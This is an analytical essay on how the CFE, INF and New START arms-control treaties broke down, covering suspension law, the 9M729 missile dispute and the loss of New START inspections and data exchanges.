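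Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, sixteen months after it invaded Ukraine. In the notice, held in the Dutch government's official register of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia repeated its old complaints about enlargement and ratification, added arms transfers, and called Finland's recent entry into NATO "the last straw". When the withdrawal took effect in November, The Moscow Times (2023) quoted the Foreign Ministry as saying that even the "formal preservation" of the treaty had become unacceptable. The NATO states announced the same day that they would suspend it. By December 2025 all the remaining parties except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine had notified the Dutch government that they were suspending the treaty. Kazakhstan was the last to do so.

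### The law of suspension

The CFE Treaty let a party withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension. A state that wanted to suspend it therefore had to rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which offers several routes:

- Article 57 allows suspension if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent.
- Article 60 covers a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as it may in arms control, any other party can suspend its own duties altogether.
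- Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. It lets a state suspend a treaty on the same strict conditions that apply to leaving one.

Russia could not easily use Article 60 of the Vienna Convention in 2007. The NATO states had not broken the 1990 treaty by declining to ratify a new one, and their promise to ratify was only political. Russia relied on the withdrawal clause instead. In a note of July 2008, it argued that a state with the right to leave a treaty for good must also have the right to stop observing it for a while. Russia believed it had met the conditions for withdrawal, and it had given the 150 days' notice that withdrawal required.

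Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, saw arguments on both sides of whether Russia could lawfully suspend the treaty. Suspension does less damage than withdrawal because the treaty can resume without a new ratification, so permitting it can help keep treaties stable. But the Vienna Convention covers withdrawal and suspension in separate articles and does not treat them as interchangeable. The United States, Canada and Türkiye objected that the treaty had no provision for suspension, and Britain reserved the right to regard the suspension as a material breach. No court ever ruled on whether it was lawful.

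Hollis also suggested a domestic reason for Russia to suspend the treaty rather than withdraw from it. Russian law let the president suspend a treaty in urgent cases but not end one without the legislature. If that was the motive, the decision is weak evidence of whether Moscow hoped to return.

By suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing, Russia kept its seat and its veto in the consultative group, and for nearly four years it continued to receive data from NATO states while providing none. The convention still requires a state that suspends a treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Hollis noted that nobody had worked out whether this would prevent a state from building up its forces beyond the old limits.

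The American response in 2011 was narrower than Russia's suspension. The United States stopped carrying out toward Russia the obligations that Russia had stopped carrying out toward it, but kept to the treaty's numerical limits. It later called such steps lawful countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but are permitted to bring a violator back into compliance.

In 2023 the NATO states suspended the whole treaty, most of them citing a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, as *United States Ceases Performance of CFE Treaty Obligations* (2012) notes, but it treats Article 62, which covers such changes, as customary law that binds all states. The United States argued in its notice that the signatories had not foreseen one party launching a full-scale invasion of another, and that none of them would have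 accepted limits without Russia.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. The treaty gave every party a right to withdraw, as the American notice acknowledged, so it is hard to argue that nobody foresaw a withdrawal. Norway nevertheless cited only Russia's withdrawal. Germany came close to the reasoning the allies had rejected in 2007. It wrote of extraordinary events that had affected its "supreme interests" and gave 150 days' notice, as if it were withdrawing. The allies' case was still much better than Russia's had been, because a large war between parties was what the treaty was meant to prevent.

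Several governments said they had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn so that it could resume if circumstances changed. Russia had also said it was open to resuming the treaty after its own suspension in 2007, and it used suspension again for New START in 2023.

### Who broke the bargain

Russia argued that the West had benefited from the treaty and then blocked its revision. *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Loshchinin, 2007) circulated a Foreign Ministry statement that called the treaty "hopelessly outdated" and accused Western governments of using "far-fetched pretexts" for more than seven years. The statement also said that the NATO countries collectively now exceeded the limits set for their bloc, most glaringly on the flanks.

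By NATO's account, Russia broke its promise to remove its troops, then unlawfully stopped observing a treaty that everyone else still honoured. The condition that Russia withdraw its troops had a basis in the treaty, which included among its principles a country's right to refuse foreign troops.

The text supports NATO on this last point. The 1990 treaty already barred any party from stationing forces on another party's territory without that party's agreement. The Russian ministry was therefore wrong that the demands had "nothing to do with" the treaty, although the status of Transnistria and Abkhazia did go beyond it.

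The Russian claim about numbers is also doubtful. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it false, because the limits applied to the western group named in the treaty, not to NATO as such. In January 2007 the 22 NATO members that belonged to the treaty, including former Warsaw Pact states, reported 61,281 items, well below the 78,800 allowed in total under the original ceilings for a single bloc. They could still have exceeded the limits in one category or on the flanks, where Russia had particular reason to worry.

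Russia had a better case on the substance. The treaty still assigned Poland to Russia's side and placed no limits on the Baltic states. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that if the balance of forces shifts and the parties do not adjust the limits, the disadvantaged party will become interested in cheating or leaving. The NATO states had agreed on an adjustment in 1999, then withheld ratification over an issue that mattered a great deal to Georgia and Moldova but had little effect on the overall balance.

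If NATO members had ratified the adapted treaty, Russia might have stayed in for some years, since it had ratified the treaty itself and asked for it to enter into force. But in 2007 Russia also demanded an end to its flank limits and compensation for NATO enlargement, neither of which the adapted treaty provided. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that Russia found the inspections too intrusive and obstructed them when it could. Some contemporaries thought the real cause of the suspension was the American plan to put missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, a dispute that followed from the end of the ABM Treaty. Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007) gave this explanation, but the plan was not among the six reasons Russia listed in July 2007, which concerned NATO enlargement, American forces in Bulgaria and Romania,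 and the unratified treaty.

No war prompted Russia to suspend the CFE Treaty in 2007. Its disputes over Georgia and Moldova were years old, and neither was then a shooting war. Later wars made the suspension permanent. After 2008 Russia and NATO could no longer agree on whose consent Russian troops needed, and after 2022 no NATO government was likely to send Russia a list of its bases.

### What the limits restrained after 2007

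By the time Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, its limits were not forcing anyone to disarm. In January 2007, the treaty's NATO members held about 60 per cent of the equipment their national quotas allowed, and Russia held 23,266 items against a quota of 28,216, or 82 per cent. European governments had cut their armies because they no longer expected a large war and wanted to spend the money on other things. Most would probably have stayed below their quotas without the treaty.

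Russia provided no detailed reports after 2007, so treaty data cannot show whether it later exceeded its quota, though it could have added almost 5,000 items without doing so. The overall ceilings were meant to prevent one alliance from attacking another across the whole continent, so Russia could have complied fully with them and still had enough equipment to invade a neighbour. The flank limits and notification rules would have done more to hinder an army preparing to attack Georgia or Ukraine, but Russia had stopped observing both.

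NATO said in March 2008 that one-sided compliance could not continue indefinitely, but its members kept to the treaty's limits for another fifteen years. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 suspension gave them more freedom to deploy forces in places such as Romania and Bulgaria, and let them stop sending information to countries close to Russia. John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that the treaty had been dead for years, but that Russia had still been receiving other parties' annual reports. Some parties had stopped sending theirs in 2011.

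By 2007, the treaty's inspections and data exchanges were probably worth more than its ceilings, because they showed each government what forces its neighbours had and where. They were among the first parts of the treaty to end. The ceilings lasted another sixteen years, but they bound only one side.

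## A disputed violation: the INF Treaty, 2014–2019

The INF Treaty ended over a dispute about one Russian missile. In July 2014, four months after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this for five years and accused the United States of violations in return. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Russia had probably started work on the missile about a decade before it took Crimea, so the missile was probably not a response to the conflict over Ukraine. China, which the treaty did not bind, was also a factor in the American decision.

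### A ban on one class of missile

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of 4,000 km. From Soviet territory it could reach most NATO countries but not the United States. Some European leaders doubted that an American president would retaliate for an attack on Europe if that meant Soviet strikes on American cities. In 1979 NATO agreed to station 108 American ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries and to offer the Soviet Union talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

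The talks led to the 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Putin came to resent the treaty, and in 2017 he called it "unilateral disarmament by the Soviet side".

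The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, even if they closely resembled banned ones. It also bound only the United States and the Soviet Union's successors, so China, India, Iran and others could still build the types of missiles that Washington and Moscow had scrapped.

The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's consultative body, met in October 2003 and did not meet again for thirteen years. Routine inspections had ended in 2001, so a government that suspected the other of building a new missile had no right to visit the factory or the test range.

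The old inspections might not have caught the Russian missile anyway. They covered only sites that the treaty designated, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and a secret programme could have avoided those. But inspectors can openly describe what they saw. The United States was hampered from the start because its accusation rested on intelligence, which made it harder to prove without revealing how the information was obtained.

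### The 9M729

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* (2018) sets out the American case. Coats said Russia had probably begun developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Russia started flight tests late in that decade, he said, and finished them by 2015. He added that the missile closely resembled legal ones from the same design bureau, Novator, and that Russia tested it at a site it also used for those.

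According to Coats, Russia exploited a treaty exception that let a party test a cruise missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 at well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile at less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test could look legal to observers who did not know that the missile was the same. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a truck and fly a banned distance.

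When the State Department first publicly found Russia in violation, in July 2014, it neither named the missile nor described the evidence. American officials gave Russia details in private, including the coordinates of the tests, but Russia said it did not know which missile they meant. It acknowledged the 9M729 only after Washington published the name in late 2017. It then described the weapon as an upgrade of its short-range Iskander missile and said it had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test that September. That test proves little about compliance, because the treaty defined range as the distance a missile could fly before running out of fuel.

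The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) that Washington had taken four years to name the missile and had offered no proof. Coats's answer to such complaints was that Russia kept asking for information to find out how the United States had detected the missile. Both claims could be true, since Washington had a reason to protect its sources and other countries could check little for themselves.

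Some independent experts were sceptical. In 2017 Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center told The Moscow Times that a report of missile units at the Kapustin Yar test range was hard to believe, because nobody would deploy missiles permanently at a test site. His doubt was about where the missiles were, not how far they could fly. The Congressional Research Service says that one unit stayed at the range and another moved to a different base in December 2016.

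The case against Russia was strong all the same. Democratic and Republican administrations both concluded that Russia had violated the treaty, and Russia changed its account once it could no longer deny that the missile existed. It never explained the long flights from the fixed launcher. NATO governments were slower to accept the American finding. They called a violation "the most plausible assessment" in July 2018 and endorsed the finding outright that December. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making such claims, but they fit the earlier American account.

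### Russia's counter-charges

Russia had complaints of its own, some of them older than the American one.

| Russian charge | Raised since | American answer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States tested its missile defences against target missiles that were really banned medium-range missiles | 1999 | The treaty allowed old rocket stages in research |
| Armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile | 2001 | Drones return to base and are not missiles |
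| Mk-41 launchers at missile defence sites in Europe could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | 2014 | The launchers on land lacked the software and equipment to do so |

The complaint about drones had some basis in the treaty's text, which defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift. Armed drones fit that definition, although the negotiators in 1987 were hardly thinking of reusable aircraft. Russia also flies armed drones, so a strict reading would have caused trouble for both countries.

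The launchers mattered more to Russia's security. The United States had opened a missile defence site in Romania in 2016 and was building another in Poland. Both used a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which American warships use to fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia could not tell from satellite pictures which missiles were in the tubes. It first raised the issue in the year Washington went public about the 9M729, which suggests a tactical motive, but the worry was reasonable. Letting Russian experts visit the sites might have eased it with little disadvantage to the United States.

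None of these complaints excused the 9M729, because even a material breach by the United States would have entitled Russia only to suspend the treaty, not to build the banned missile secretly and deny it.

### Six years of meetings

American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. The White House (2019) counted more than 30 meetings over the nearly six years that followed. Experts met in September 2014 and April 2015 without result. The United States then called the Special Verification Commission, which met in November 2016. Both sides repeated their charges, and the next month Russia evidently deployed the missile.

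In December 2017 the Trump administration announced its response. It would keep talking with Russia, put trade restrictions on Novator and another Russian company, Titan, and begin research on an American ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed such research as long as nobody built or flew the missile. The administration would end the research and the trade restrictions if Russia destroyed its missiles. At a second meeting of the commission that month, the two delegations agreed that the treaty was important and that they would work to preserve it. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability".

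Ten months later, on 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. European members of NATO persuaded him to allow Russia a 60-day grace period, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the grace period on 4 December, together with a formal finding that Russia was in material breach.

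The last serious meeting took place in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range, in exchange for a US demonstration that American launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused. Andrea Thompson, their chief negotiator, said that looking at the missile would not confirm how far it could fly, and that Russia had to destroy the missiles verifiably. Eight days later Russia showed a 9M729 canister to foreign military attachés, but the United States and most of its allies stayed away.

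Thompson was right about the missile, but Washington could still have tested the offer, for instance by requesting flight data or inspections at Russian bases. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the Americans had not even asked for details. But Russia had spent five years denying that it knew which missile the Americans meant, and they had little reason to believe that a display would lead to anything more.

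On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the usual supreme-interests clause, offering to cancel the notice if Russia returned to compliance. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and Putin said it was doing so because the United States had suspended its own (American Society of International Law, 2019). Russia's case was weaker than the American one, because it had never formally acted on its complaints in the twenty years since it first raised one.

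Russia also had less international sympathy than in the ABM dispute. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly, which had voted to preserve the ABM Treaty, rejected a Russian resolution on the INF Treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions.

### Violation, Crimea and China

The annexation of Crimea did not cause the violation. American intelligence agencies had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, and the Obama administration told members of Congress about it in late 2011. Even earlier, in October 2004, Russian Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov had told his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty, and in 2007 he proposed that both countries leave together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes Russia as apparently on the verge of leaving in the 2000s, much as the United States had left the ABM Treaty.

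Russia could have given notice of withdrawal, as Bush had done with the ABM Treaty in 2001. Coats believed that it cheated instead because it wanted to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built its own force. This makes sense, since an open withdrawal would have freed the Americans to put missiles back in Europe and brought Russia the blame for ending the treaty.

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 may have affected how both governments handled the dispute. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile* (2014) noted that Washington was making its allegations public at a highly strained time, after they had "simmered for some time". The Obama administration might have kept them private for longer had it still hoped for good relations with Moscow. Russia had finished testing the missile by 2015, and may have been more willing to deploy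 it at the end of 2016 because it had less goodwill in the West left to lose. Both effects are plausible, but neither government has released documents that would confirm them.

There is better evidence that the two governments tried to keep the treaty separate from Ukraine. In August 2014 Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that the United States was "wholly committed" to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2017 Shannon argued that tension with Russia made such agreements more necessary. Russia did not offer to give up the missile in return for sanctions relief. But in October 2016 it suspended a different agreement, on disposing of surplus plutonium, and its Foreign Ministry said the main reasons were American sanctions over Crimea and the build-up of American forces near Russia's borders.

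China mattered because it was building large numbers of the missiles that the treaty forbade the United States to have. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. John Bolton had argued in 2011 that Washington should either bring more countries into the treaty or abandon it. He became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, after the administration had promised to preserve the treaty and before it decided to leave, and he went to Moscow to convey the decision.

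Other countries' missiles had also bothered Russia. In the 2000s Ivanov complained about missiles in countries near Russia's borders, and in Munich in 2007 Putin named North and South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as having missiles that Russia could not have. He left out China, presumably to avoid offending a partner. In 2007 Washington and Moscow jointly invited all countries to give up such missiles. Russia followed with a written proposal in 2008, and France made a similar one. None of these efforts succeeded. China was not interested, understandably, since it would have had to scrap most of its missile force while the United States could still threaten the same targets from ships and aircraft.

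That American advantage also weakens the argument that China forced the United States to leave. The treaty had never restricted the Tomahawks on American ships in the Pacific. Ground launchers are cheaper and harder to sink, but they need a country willing to host them. When Defence Secretary Mark Esper talked of putting missiles in Asia in August 2019, South Korea's defence ministry said it had no plan to accept any (Arms Control Association, 2019). China's build-up had also gone on for many years without leading any earlier administration to withdraw.

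Russia's violation was probably the most important cause of the treaty's collapse, followed by concern about China, with Crimea well behind both. Without the violation, the United States would have had no grounds to suspend the treaty and far less support in Europe. Trump might still have withdrawn over China, since Bush had left the ABM Treaty without accusing anyone of cheating, but it would have been harder. China probably explains why Washington gave up when it did and showed little interest in Russia's offers. If the treaty had bound every country with the missiles it banned, the administration would have had more reason to keep pressing Russia to comply.

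The INF Treaty is therefore a poor example of a treaty ended by an unrelated crisis. Russia began to break it in peacetime, and both Russia's violation and the US withdrawal had to do with missiles. The crisis over Ukraine made a settlement less likely, but the two governments had not been close to one before it. The case better illustrates how hard it is to keep a two-party limit when other countries are building the same weapon. A compute cap that left out a capable state could face the same problem.

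### What followed

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from an island off California, and it flew more than 500 km. The speed of the test shows that research begun in 2017, the year Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop such a missile, had prepared for a possible exit. The test used a Mk-41 launcher, and Putin said this proved Russia's old complaint about the launchers in Romania and Poland. The Pentagon answered that the test launcher was not the same system as the one in Europe. The test did show that a Mk-41 on land could fire a Tomahawk, but not that the European sites were ready to do so.

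In Washington the parties argued over who was to blame. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, said that Russia had never abided by the treaty. Critics said that Trump had helped Putin by leaving it instead of trying serious diplomacy. They had a point about the immediate result, because Russia already had several battalions of 9M729s and no longer had to hide them, while the United States had nothing comparable ready. But Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. Russia could already reach the same targets with missiles on ships.

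When Putin suspended the treaty in February 2019, he offered a moratorium. Russia would not deploy new medium-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 and did not count it as a banned missile. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO took matching steps, and he proposed mutual inspections of American launchers in Europe and Russian missiles in Kaliningrad. This was more than Russia had offered while the treaty was in force, but the two sides never agreed on these proposals.

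The promise formally lasted until 4 August 2025, when the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. The ministry pointed to American missile systems in Europe and Asia, including the Typhon, a trailer-mounted Tomahawk launcher that the US Army had taken to the Philippines in April 2024. Russia had already used a medium-range missile in war by then, firing an Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis 2025) gives the missile's probable range as about 3,500 km when it carries several warheads, well within the range the INF Treaty had banned.

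Russia has since moved the Oreshnik closer to NATO. Lewis and his colleagues used satellite pictures to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as the likely base. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, 2026). Russian state media treat the deployment as fact. In October, RIA Novosti's *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"* (2026) described the missiles as protecting the western outpost of Russia's military alliance.

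American deployments have gone further in Asia than in Europe, which supports the view that China weighed heavily in the decision to leave. The Typhon was at a Marine base in Japan for training in September 2025. In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration effectively shelved the Biden administration's plan for a temporary Typhon unit in Germany (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). In July, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil (Defense News, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, 2026). According to internal German documents, the first missile is due in 2031, two years later than planned (Großwald, *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production*, 2026).

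## Loss of inspections: New START, 2020–2026

New START's inspections ended almost six years before its limits did. The United States and Russia stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty's other obligations then lapsed one at a time until little remained except the limits, which expired with the treaty on 5 February 2026. Of the four treaties, New START was the most directly damaged by an outside crisis.

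### How each side checked the other

New START's central limits were 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each deployed missile counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, so if two missiles looked identical in satellite images, one could count as four warheads and the other as one.

Twice a year each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations it sent a notice whenever a weapon changed status or location, for example when a submarine entered long maintenance and its warheads were no longer counted. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notices, or nearly six a day, according to the American Journal of International Law's *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They could also share flight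 data from up to five missile tests a year.

Inspections tested whether the declarations were true. Each side could make up to 18 a year. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the most important kind, in which the hosts stated how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried and the inspectors then picked one missile to check. They could check up to ten missiles a year this way.

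Even a small sample of ten missiles a year is enough to make cheating risky. Suppose one Russian missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared. Ten random checks a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of them in the first year, and an 88 per cent chance over two years. Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers in 2022, so with one extra warhead on each overloaded missile, it would have gained about 50 warheads by taking that risk.

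The Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides settled questions about carrying out the treaty, had to meet at least twice a year. The negotiators had tried to leave it little to do by writing detailed rules, which even specified that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team, said in *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that disagreements were inevitable however detailed the text.

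### From a pause to a refusal

The two governments had carried out 328 inspections when they halted them in March 2020, about as many as the treaty allowed over nine years. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. Late in 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office, President Joe Biden agreed with Putin to extend the treaty by the full five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia evidently still wanted the limits in early 2021, a year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

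Inspections did not resume after the extension. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts that the two sides discussed restarting them from mid-2021 but could not agree. The commission last met in October 2021. Inspections had gone ahead by default before the pandemic, but after the pause they could resume only when both governments were ready to host them, so Russia could prevent them by not agreeing to a restart.

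After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off a separate dialogue on future arms control that the two governments had begun the year before, but it still wanted inspections to resume. In June it declined to renew the mutual pause on inspections, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection, under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases.

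*Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave practical reasons for Russia's exemption from inspections. The ministry said that Western sanctions had ended normal flights between the two countries, US allies had closed their airspace to Russian planes, and Russian crews had trouble getting transit visas, while American inspectors faced none of these obstacles. It also mentioned rising Covid cases in the United States. It called the exemption temporary and said Russia would lift it once the two sides solved the travel problems.

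The State Department replied that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites, and Russia had named none. It also said that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling to the United States. The complaint about flights was plausible, but the reasons Russia gave soon changed, and a shortage of flights doesn't explain why it would not meet in Egypt. In November, four days before the commission was due to meet there, Russia postponed the session, blaming the "extremely negative situation" in relations with Washington. It then refused to set a new date because of American words and actions over the war, according to the Arms Control Association.

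On 31 January 2023 the United States formally found that Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the commission meeting in time. A State Department spokesperson said the next day that all Russia had to do was admit inspectors and come to a meeting.

### Putin's suspension and the American response

Three weeks later, on 21 February, Putin told parliament that Russia was suspending its participation. He stressed that it was not withdrawing. The Russian Foreign Ministry set out the reasons that day:

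- Washington was openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, which contradicted the treaty's preamble and amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.
- Ukraine had attacked Russian strategic bases with American technical and intelligence help, while the United States was demanding to inspect those same bases.
- Britain and France had nuclear weapons that the treaty did not count, although NATO treated them as part of its strength.
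- The United States was expanding its missile defences, although Russia had warned in 2010 that the treaty could survive only if it did not.
- The United States had removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by renaming them or by converting them in ways that Russia could not check.

The second reason, and the one most specific to the war, was that Ukrainian drones had struck air bases that housed strategic bombers. Putin called NATO's request to inspect those bases "some kind of theater of the absurd," according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Inspectors see where weapons are and how a base works, so a country under attack has good reason to keep out officials of the government arming its enemy.

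The last complaint was serious if true, because in March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the treaty limit, and 100 more would have put it well over. The State Department rejected the charge. But the Americans had disabled four missile tubes on each ballistic missile submarine to comply with the treaty, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them after it ended. Reversible conversions may still have met the treaty's rules, but Russia reasonably wanted to look closely at them.

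Most of these problems, including American missile defences, British and French weapons and the disputed conversions, already existed when Putin agreed to the extension in 2021. The difference by 2023 was the war, which supports the view that it was the main cause of the suspension. The same evidence also fits Messmer's explanation that Russia no longer wanted American visitors.

As with the CFE Treaty, Russia claimed a right to suspend that the treaty did not mention, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Kacprzyk (2023), in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, written for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, noted that for inspections the suspension only confirmed the existing state of affairs. But it also brought a new loss of information, because Russia stopped sending notices on 28 February, the day the suspension took legal effect, and missed its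 next data declaration.

The United States proposed an emergency meeting of the commission in March, which Russia rejected. The United States then withheld its own data declaration, though it voluntarily published its totals in May, and from 1 June it withheld its notices as well. It called the withholding a countermeasure that it would reverse if Russia returned to compliance. As with the CFE Treaty after 2011, withholding information did not bring Russia back.

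| Part of the treaty | When it stopped | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020 | Joint pause for the pandemic; Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| Consultative commission | After October 2021 | Russia called off the November 2022 session and all later ones |
| Russian data and notices | February 2023 | Suspension |
| American data and notices | March to June 2023 | Countermeasures |
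| Central limits | February 2026 | Expiry |

The parts of New START that required the most cooperation stopped first. Inspections require visas, flights and a host willing to open a base, and meetings require two delegations in a room. A declaration can be sent by email, but it reveals to an adversary where the weapons are. Keeping to the limits required no contact and constrained Russia little, because it was not planning a much larger force. The CFE Treaty also lost its inspections and data exchanges before its ceilings.

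### The promises that remained

Russia promised to observe the central limits until the treaty expired, and the United States did the same. Russia also said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a 1988 US-Soviet agreement, which requires each side to give at least 24 hours' warning before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. Each notice must include the planned date, launch area and impact area.

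Launch notices are easier to keep up than inspections because they mainly protect the sender. A country that tests a missile without warning risks the other side mistaking it for an attack. The notice also reveals little, since American and Russian sensors would detect the launch anyway. New START had its own rule on launch notices, but Russia's suspension of the treaty did not affect the separate 1988 launch notification agreement, which was still working when New START expired.

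Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the state news agency TASS that the limits and the launch notices were enough to keep the situation predictable for the time being. The State Department disagreed because it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limits, the more important of the two promises.

Washington also offered to talk about what would follow the treaty. On the day of the suspension, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was ready to discuss strategic arms whatever else was happening in the world. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan repeated the offer in June 2023, without preconditions, and Russia turned it down. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* reports that Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, complained in January 2024 that Moscow was linking arms control to other politics in a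 way nobody had since the Cold War. He was exaggerating, since NATO had held up the adapted CFE Treaty over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and Washington itself had broken off the dialogue with Russia over Ukraine.

### Whether Russia stayed under 1,550

In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. It also reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 160 below the limit, and 759 launchers and bombers in total. Russia therefore had plenty of room under the launcher limits, which satellites can check fairly well, but almost none under the warhead limit.

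American assessments became less certain each year. In January 2023 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant. A year later it found no significant activity above the limits as of July 2023 but warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", as Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reported. In January 2025 it had "high confidence" that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it also judged that Russia had probably stayed near the warhead limit for long periods and at times "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". The department called this "a serious compliance concern", though not a threat to US national security.

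A small excess may not have been deliberate. Warheads enter and leave the count when submarines come out of maintenance or missiles go into storage, so a country that keeps its total near 1,549 can exceed the limit for a few weeks. If the treaty had been working, Russia would have reported such changes and the commission could have discussed them. In December 2024, Russia told the United States that it would keep to the limits but refused to discuss the concern.

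American satellites could still photograph silos, submarines in port, bombers on airfields and many of the trucks that carry Russia's mobile missiles. They could not show how many warheads the missiles carried, so analysts had to estimate this from the number of missiles and their typical loads. Much of what analysts knew about those loads presumably came from earlier declarations and inspections, and it became less reliable as Russia changed its missiles or their loads.

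Satellites and other remote sensors were still useful. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the finding of a possible small excess was based on them, not on inspections. It has proposed that states without inspectors in each other's countries agree to make their forces easier to observe from space. This could verify the number of launchers and the location of bombers, but it would still be difficult to verify warhead numbers, which were what the United States doubted.

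The State Department admitted that resuming inspections and declarations would not have removed all doubt, since inspectors saw only a few missiles. But the inspections also meant that a country making a false declaration risked being caught. Russia made no declarations after 2022, so it no longer ran that risk.

Less certainty can also make both arsenals grow. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military at the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence agencies would replace narrow estimates with wide ranges. Commanders planning for the high end would probably ask for more weapons, even if neither side had cheated.

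### Putin's offer and the expiry

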